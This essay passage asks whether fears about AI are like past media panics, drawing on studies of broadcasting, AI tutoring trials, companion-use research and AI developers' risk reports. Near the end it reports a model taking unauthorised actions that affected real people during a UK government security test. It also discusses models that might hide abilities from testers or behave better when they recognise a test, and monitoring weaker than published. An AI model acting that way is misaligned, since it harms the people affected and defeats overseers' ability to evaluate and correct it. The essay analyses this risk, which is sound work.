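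The verdict of "real risk" is also open to question. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) responded to an earlier article on the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). He objects that they called highly uncertain risks real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or reported statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. They also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not count the ignored dangers by the same method.

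*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished manuscript written with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, started from 71 suggested parallels to the alarm about climate change. Green and Armstrong kept the 26 that involved forecasts of human catastrophe, backing from experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. They judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate. Governments had acted in 23 cases and, in Green and Armstrong's judgment, done harm in 20.

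The statistician Andrew Gelman had worked on one of the 26 alarms, the danger of radon gas in homes. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) points out that the manuscript scores the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that the gas saved lives. Radon is usually thought to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk, so the two counts classify the same alarm differently. Gelman liked the general method and thought small, limited dangers might teach us something about large ones, but he advised starting over.

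All of these counts concern health and the environment, and none includes a fear about what a new medium does to the mind. The fairest count is modest evidence against the premise that past alarms were mostly false, but only for health warnings. The evidence for that premise about media consists of examples.

### What counts as a false alarm

Anyone counting media alarms would also have to decide which ones were false, and this is harder than it looks. In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 goes through the usual examples and argues that the predictions came true. Books did reduce people's ability to recite epic poems, machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did produce revolutionaries. Alexander agrees about coffee in a footnote, saying that coffee-house organising contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. On this view,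 later generations laugh at the warnings because they like the results.

algon33 concedes that the critics got many details wrong, often relied on a vague sense of dread, and missed large benefits. "Coffee shops will destroy society" is a much bigger claim than that rebels will meet in them. Some of the post's own claims are also too strong, such as that television and the internet "did destroy" people's ability to read complex works, for which it offers no evidence. Still, a warning has a factual part, about what will change, and an evaluative part, about whether the change is bad. Someone who lists Socrates among the false prophets has usually checked only whether people today mind.

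A warning can also be reasonable even if the disaster never happens. In early 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner count this as one of their four false positives, but they don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. When people correctly warn of a one in five chance of disaster, about four in five of their warnings will look mistaken afterwards.

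Other alarms look false because people acted on them, as Pitcher said of the Millennium Bug. A reader at Astral Codex Ten gave the example of the ozone layer, saying that climate change sceptics cite it as something experts were wrong to worry about. The Millennium Bug is a less clear example. Another reader recalled expecting serious damage because about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and being surprised at how little happened to them.

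### Measured effects of radio and television

Economists have tested some of the old fears about broadcasting by comparing places that could receive a signal with similar places that could not. These comparisons are better evidence of causation than correlations like Huang's.

Television's opponents feared it would harm conversation and community, and Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, found that they were partly right in rural Indonesia. He surveyed over 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block signals to some villages but not others. With each extra channel, villagers spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio combined, and the village had about 7 percent fewer social groups, or roughly a dozen fewer in a typical village with 179. People also reported less trust in others. Olken then compared areas of rural Indonesia as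 private channels arrived after 1993, and again found that people took part in fewer organisations.

Olken also tested the fear that weaker community life leads to worse government. Every village in the survey was building a road with public money, so he measured theft by having engineers estimate what each road should have cost. In villages with better reception, fewer people attended planning meetings, as the critics would have expected, but officials stole no more than elsewhere.

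American children who grew up with television did better on tests than its critics expected. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used the fact that television reached American cities at different times, partly because the government froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. They compared the 1965 test scores of older and younger children from the same area, who had lived with television for different lengths of time before starting school. The data covered more than 300,000 pupils. Each extra year of television before school raised adolescent scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on an IQ-type scale, and the researchers could rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The gains were largest for children whose mothers had not finished high school or whose families did not mainly speak English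 at home. For children of highly educated parents, the effect may have been slightly negative.

This result is evidence against one of the few harms Bell accepted, slower cognitive development in very young children who watch a lot of television. Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that it covers only the long-term effects of watching 1950s programmes during the preschool years. But the critics were right about how children spent their time. In a survey of 622 Boston children in 1950 and 1951, those with a television at home went to bed almost half an hour later than similar children without one, and spent less time on homework and active play.

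The worst measured effect comes from Rwanda. In 1994 the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the country's Tutsi minority during a genocide that killed at least half a million people. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages whose reception differed because of hilly terrain, and used later prosecutions to measure participation in the violence. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators, around 10 percent of the total, to the station's broadcasts. Much of the effect came through militias, whose numbers also rose in villages next to those with good reception. Reception of another station, which did not incite killing, had no such effect.

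That estimate is disputed. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, an article from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, describes a re-analysis in the journal *Civil Wars*. Its author argues that reception is a poor measure of how many people listened, because Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good, and that leaving reception out of the statistical model barely changes how well it predicts the violence. The first point is a fair reason to doubt the exact figure. The second is weaker, since broadcasts could have caused a tenth of the violence and still added little to a prediction of where it was worst. The article accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims.

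The fears about radio in Bell's essay concerned homework, reading and sleep. Anyone who counts radio among the technologies people were wrong to fear is judging it by those worries alone. A medium can prompt a false alarm and also cause a catastrophe that the alarm didn't cover, so a count of past alarms would have to judge each warning separately, rather than each technology as a whole.

### What an alarm adds to the odds

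Suppose the premise is true and most alarms are false. An alarm is then evidence of danger only if dangerous technologies cause alarm more often than safe ones. Imagine 100 new technologies, of which 10 are dangerous. If people panic about all 100, an alarm about one of them leaves its chance of being dangerous at 10 percent. Ninety percent of the alarms are false and would look foolish in a newspaper archive, even though 10 of the technologies were dangerous.

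Now suppose people are slightly more discriminating, and alarm follows 9 of the 10 dangerous technologies and 45 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 54 alarms, 45, or 83 percent, are false. But an alarm is still a reason to worry more, because a technology that causes alarm has about a 17 percent chance of being dangerous (9 in 54), compared with about 2 percent (1 in 46) for one that doesn't.

An alarm would be evidence of safety only if people panicked about safe technologies more often than about dangerous ones. One Astral Codex Ten reader reasoned that if predictions usually fail and big events usually arrive unpredicted, a prediction of AI doom should make doom seem less likely. The counts don't support this. In Mazur's cases, the amount of hype made no difference to whether a warning was true, as we would expect if hype is indiscriminate, but warnings from working scientists were more likely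 than others to be true.

### Extinction and the historical record

Warnings of human extinction need separate treatment because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Alexander considers whether the coffee argument might be a clumsy version of a better one, that "the world is never destroyed" and doomsday prophecies therefore have an abysmal record. But anyone able to compile that record will find that every prophecy failed, no matter how dangerous the past was. The failures still count against prophets who named a date that has passed, though they are much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is than the same number of failures would be for a danger that leaves witnesses.

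Smaller disasters, such as famines, wars and epidemics, leave survivors who record them, so Paul Ehrlich's failed forecast of mass famine and the predictions of a nuclear war that hasn't happened count fully as false alarms. Alexander says that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A reader replied that a sceptic would say nobody had predicted these far enough ahead. If so, a record of past predictions would leave out some of the worst disasters in history.

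## Whether fears about AI belong with fears about media

People fear AI for several unrelated reasons, but the argument from past panics also assumes that these fears are of the same kind as the ones that came to nothing. Parents and teachers worry about what chatbots do to users' minds, learning and friendships, much as their predecessors worried about radio. Other people worry about misuse, such as criminals using AI to break into computer networks or make weapons, or about misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Misuse and misalignment have little in common with the fears Bell describes in his essay.

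### Learning

Many teachers think that students who can ask a chatbot will stop working things out, much as Plato's Egyptian king thought that people who could write things down would stop remembering them. If any fear about AI is a media panic, it is probably this one. Researchers have tested it directly, so we don't have to judge it from history. They ran randomised trials, in which chance decides which students get the AI, and the results were mixed.

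Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of 48 maths classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at maths gained most. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and had an outside organisation write and run the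 tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths spent their remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld answers. Over a school year, they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than pupils who had the usual mix of teaching and other maths software. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without the AI tutor imply about the same gain per hour of practice. The trial had no group that used the website alone, so the tutor may have helped a little, but pupils mostly ignored it. Even among sessions where the typical pupil got an exercise wrong, only 17 percent included a message to the tutor.

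Other studies, cited by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found that students given generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools performed worse. In Li and colleagues' own trial of 7,200 students, instructors designed the AI tools, which included practice questions, role-plays and coaches that asked questions instead of answering them. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. This is a large gain for education research, as Li and colleagues cite a median of 0.10 for trials in schools.

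Li and colleagues think their result differs from earlier ones because instructors designed the tools for their own classes. They may be right, but their trial had no comparison classes using a ready-made tool, and it was too small to tell which designs worked. A 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described by Oreopoulos and Low, gives better evidence on design. High school students with unrestricted access to the model GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance, as a tutor would, avoided the harm.

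Teachers can rely on AI too much as well. FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports on a randomised trial in which students felt less motivated to learn when their teachers had an AI assistant, and the weaker teachers' students also scored lower in their final exams.

The trials show that the worry about learning is sometimes right, but they don't establish that AI harms learning when it does the work and helps when it makes students do more of it. Bastani's experiment fits that explanation well. However, the Tennessee tutor also withheld answers, and the gains there were about what Khan Academy produces without the tutor. A school choosing a tutor can still learn far more from these trials than from the history of dime novels, so the argument from past panics fails here at its third premise, that no specific evidence about AI outweighs the historical record. The trials are also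 evidence against the general fear that AI makes students stupid.

### Friendship

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. As with Huang's correlations, the loneliness may have come first, or shyness or illness could lead to both loneliness and using AI as a friend. The survey also doesn't suggest that machines have replaced human friends, since about 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

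An experiment can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. After two weeks, the fourteen-day group was slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), had met more people in person, and had spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use. Some said they had asked other people for help instead.

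This is causal evidence of a small harm from ordinary use. It is limited evidence about AI companions, because 84 percent of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. The participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers to questions about loneliness.

The fear that AI will isolate people resembles earlier fears about media. By Bell's account, Malesherbes worried that newspapers isolated their readers, and television's opponents worried that it would hurt conversation. Olken's study of Indonesian villages found that broadcasting did reduce social life somewhat. So even someone who classes AI with earlier media can't assume that this fear is a false alarm, though a panic over harms this modest would still be out of proportion.

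### Who gives the warning

Warnings about AI misuse and misalignment differ from Bell's cases partly in who gives them. Bell's critics include a philosopher, a statesman, several doctors and a music magazine. Only Gessner, who wrote and published books himself, made the thing he was complaining about. Many warnings about AI come from the people building it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines how the company's own models might contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, by speeding up AI research, or by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies, mentions that workers at one of them posted gloomy messages about AI ending human life.

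AI developers know more about their systems than a bishop knew about television. In Mazur's count, working scientists' warnings proved more reliable than other people's, which is some reason to listen to developers. But a company with products to sell may not be comparable to a scientist doing ordinary research.

Andreessen used that difference in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wrong, and bootleggers supported the ban because they could then sell alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers stand to gain from the alarm. They include the heads of large AI companies, who would profit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

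The charge is a good reason to read proposals for regulation carefully. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opposed rules of that kind but had recommended licences for the most capable systems. A licence could easily protect whoever already has one. The charge explains much less convincingly why a company would publish evidence that its own model misbehaved. Alarming stories might conceivably advertise a model's power, but they also frighten customers and regulators. Investors in AI, including Andreessen, have an interest in the opposite conclusion, so ignoring interested parties would exclude much of the debate on both sides.

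A stronger reply is that experts have been wrong about their own field. In the 1980s Eric Drexler, an engineer who pioneered the idea of molecular machines, described how they might copy themselves out of control and consume the living world, a scenario he called "grey goo". By about 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, expected advanced nanotechnology within roughly ten years and wanted a single international body to control its development. The engineering turned out to be far too difficult, and hardly anyone now expects an accidental outbreak of grey goo. Some of those who took the danger seriously, including Drexler and Yudkowsky, went on to write about the risks of AI.

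This is a much closer precedent than the bicycle. The warnings came from people with technical knowledge, described a mechanism, predicted a global catastrophe, and called for strict international control. These warnings should make us less confident in any argument about how a machine nobody has built will behave, and in the timing of the same people's forecasts. But Drexler and Yudkowsky no longer agree. Drexler doubts that the first highly intelligent AI systems will have goals of their own, and considers a takeover much less likely than Yudkowsky does.

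The grey goo forecast also failed because nobody ever built the self-copying machines it warned about. Warnings about AI can no longer fail for that reason, since capable AI systems are in daily use and researchers can test them. The warnings could still be wrong about what more advanced systems will do.

One nanotechnology case isn't enough to show how often warnings from the people building a technology come true. Someone concerned about AI has proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. For each claim, the researchers would record whether several people working on the technology thought it dangerous, and whether the argument could have survived scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have made this dataset. Mazur came closest by recording whether a warning came from scientists, officials or advocates, but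 his cases end in 1971 and he did not put the people who built the technology in a separate category.

Such a dataset would be useful, but it would have two problems. People who know how a technology turned out will find it hard to judge fairly whether a warning looked sensible beforehand, so researchers would need to hide the outcomes from whoever rates the arguments. There may also be very few technologies whose own builders predicted a catastrophe. If researchers found eight cases and three of the warnings were right, the true rate of correct warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to three in four.

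### The predicted harm

The critics Bell describes mostly expected new media to make people forgetful, distracted, lonely or vulgar. People who misuse AI could do a different kind of damage. According to Guzman, even Andreessen agreed that AI would make it easier to commit crimes, and he suggested using AI for defence. Andreessen's essay therefore does not support dismissing fear of misuse as a panic.

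People who worry about misalignment predict harms as severe as human extinction. The severity of a predicted harm does not make it more likely, and McKenzie and Mueller point out that predictions of catastrophe also have a poor record. Their examples, overpopulation and nuclear war, are better comparisons for this fear than novels or radio. But forecasts of famine depend on crops and birth rates, and forecasts of nuclear war depend on governments, so their failure is weak evidence about whether an AI system will follow instructions.

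Some coverage of AI does resemble a media panic. Butterick complains that newspapers keep imagining rogue AIs that escape and design a supervirus. He calls such scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they offer no realistic path to policy. He objects only to how the press depicts the danger, and still thinks a failure of alignment could cause a catastrophe.

### Mechanism and tests

Some of the critics in Bell's essay proposed a mechanism for the harm they feared. The Victorian doctors who warned against too much study did so and were wrong, so a detailed explanation is worth little until someone tests it.

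Researchers are now testing parts of the case for worrying about misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that one of its models took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Incidents like this show that a system can act against its developers' wishes, but they don't show that it could cause a catastrophe. To do that, it would also need to be able to overcome people's efforts to stop it.

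Anthropic tries to estimate that chance in its *Risk Report*. The report lists specific pathways to disaster and divides its argument into claims that critics can attack separately. Two of these are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that any severe misalignment the company has not noticed is unlikely to be present across all of a model's behaviour. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave better when they do.

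METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

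The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

This is evidence against the view that AI models were about to cause a catastrophe in the summer of 2026. It is much weaker evidence that later models will be safe. If the risk is low because current models can't do enough damage, it will stay low only if later models can't either, or if somebody finds better ways to make them safe.

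A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July 2026, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It was fairly reassured about the models but worried about the methods for checking them. None of these judgments depends on what happened to earlier alarms. METR reached them by examining the evidence about AI, a step that people can skip if they argue from past panics instead.

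### Whether a mistake could be undone

If a school adopts an AI tutor and grades fall, it can stop using the tutor. The students will have lost a term, which matters, but other schools can learn from the mistake. People have handled most new media this way. Film survived a series of bans and classifications partly because no single mistake about it, whether too strict or too lenient, was permanent.

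People could also correct some failures of AI after they happen. A company can often repair the damage from a cyberattack, and can withdraw a model that gives bad advice. But nobody can recall a model once copies are on other people's computers, and an engineered epidemic would kill people before anyone could learn from it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, apparently for this reason. Society adapted to the last ten technologies by making mistakes and correcting them, so that record offers no reassurance about mistakes that can't be corrected.

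Precaution can also do permanent harm. If a halt to AI delayed the discovery of a drug, the deaths of McKenzie's patients would be as irreversible as those of the victims of an attack. So irreversibility is a reason to act before the evidence is complete only when the measure would do much less harm than the disaster it might prevent. Testing a model before release meets that condition far more easily than stopping all research does.

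### The pace of change

A better case for calm rests on how quickly people can put AI to use, rather than on the history of panics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found ways to change them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology rather than something like a separate species.

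Kapoor and colleagues offer evidence about AI itself. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This result is compatible with METR's concern about automated research, since much AI research consists of code and experiments that a computer can check, but it counts against forecasts that AI will take over all research very soon.

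Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will remake every hospital and law firm in a few years, but a weaker reason to doubt the dangers of misuse, because a criminal can use a model to break into a network before hospitals have reorganised around AI. Misalignment could also cause harm inside an AI company before other industries adopt the technology, since developers are among the first to use their own models. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want much more work on making society able to withstand attacks and accidents, which implies that they don't see fear of AI as only a panic.
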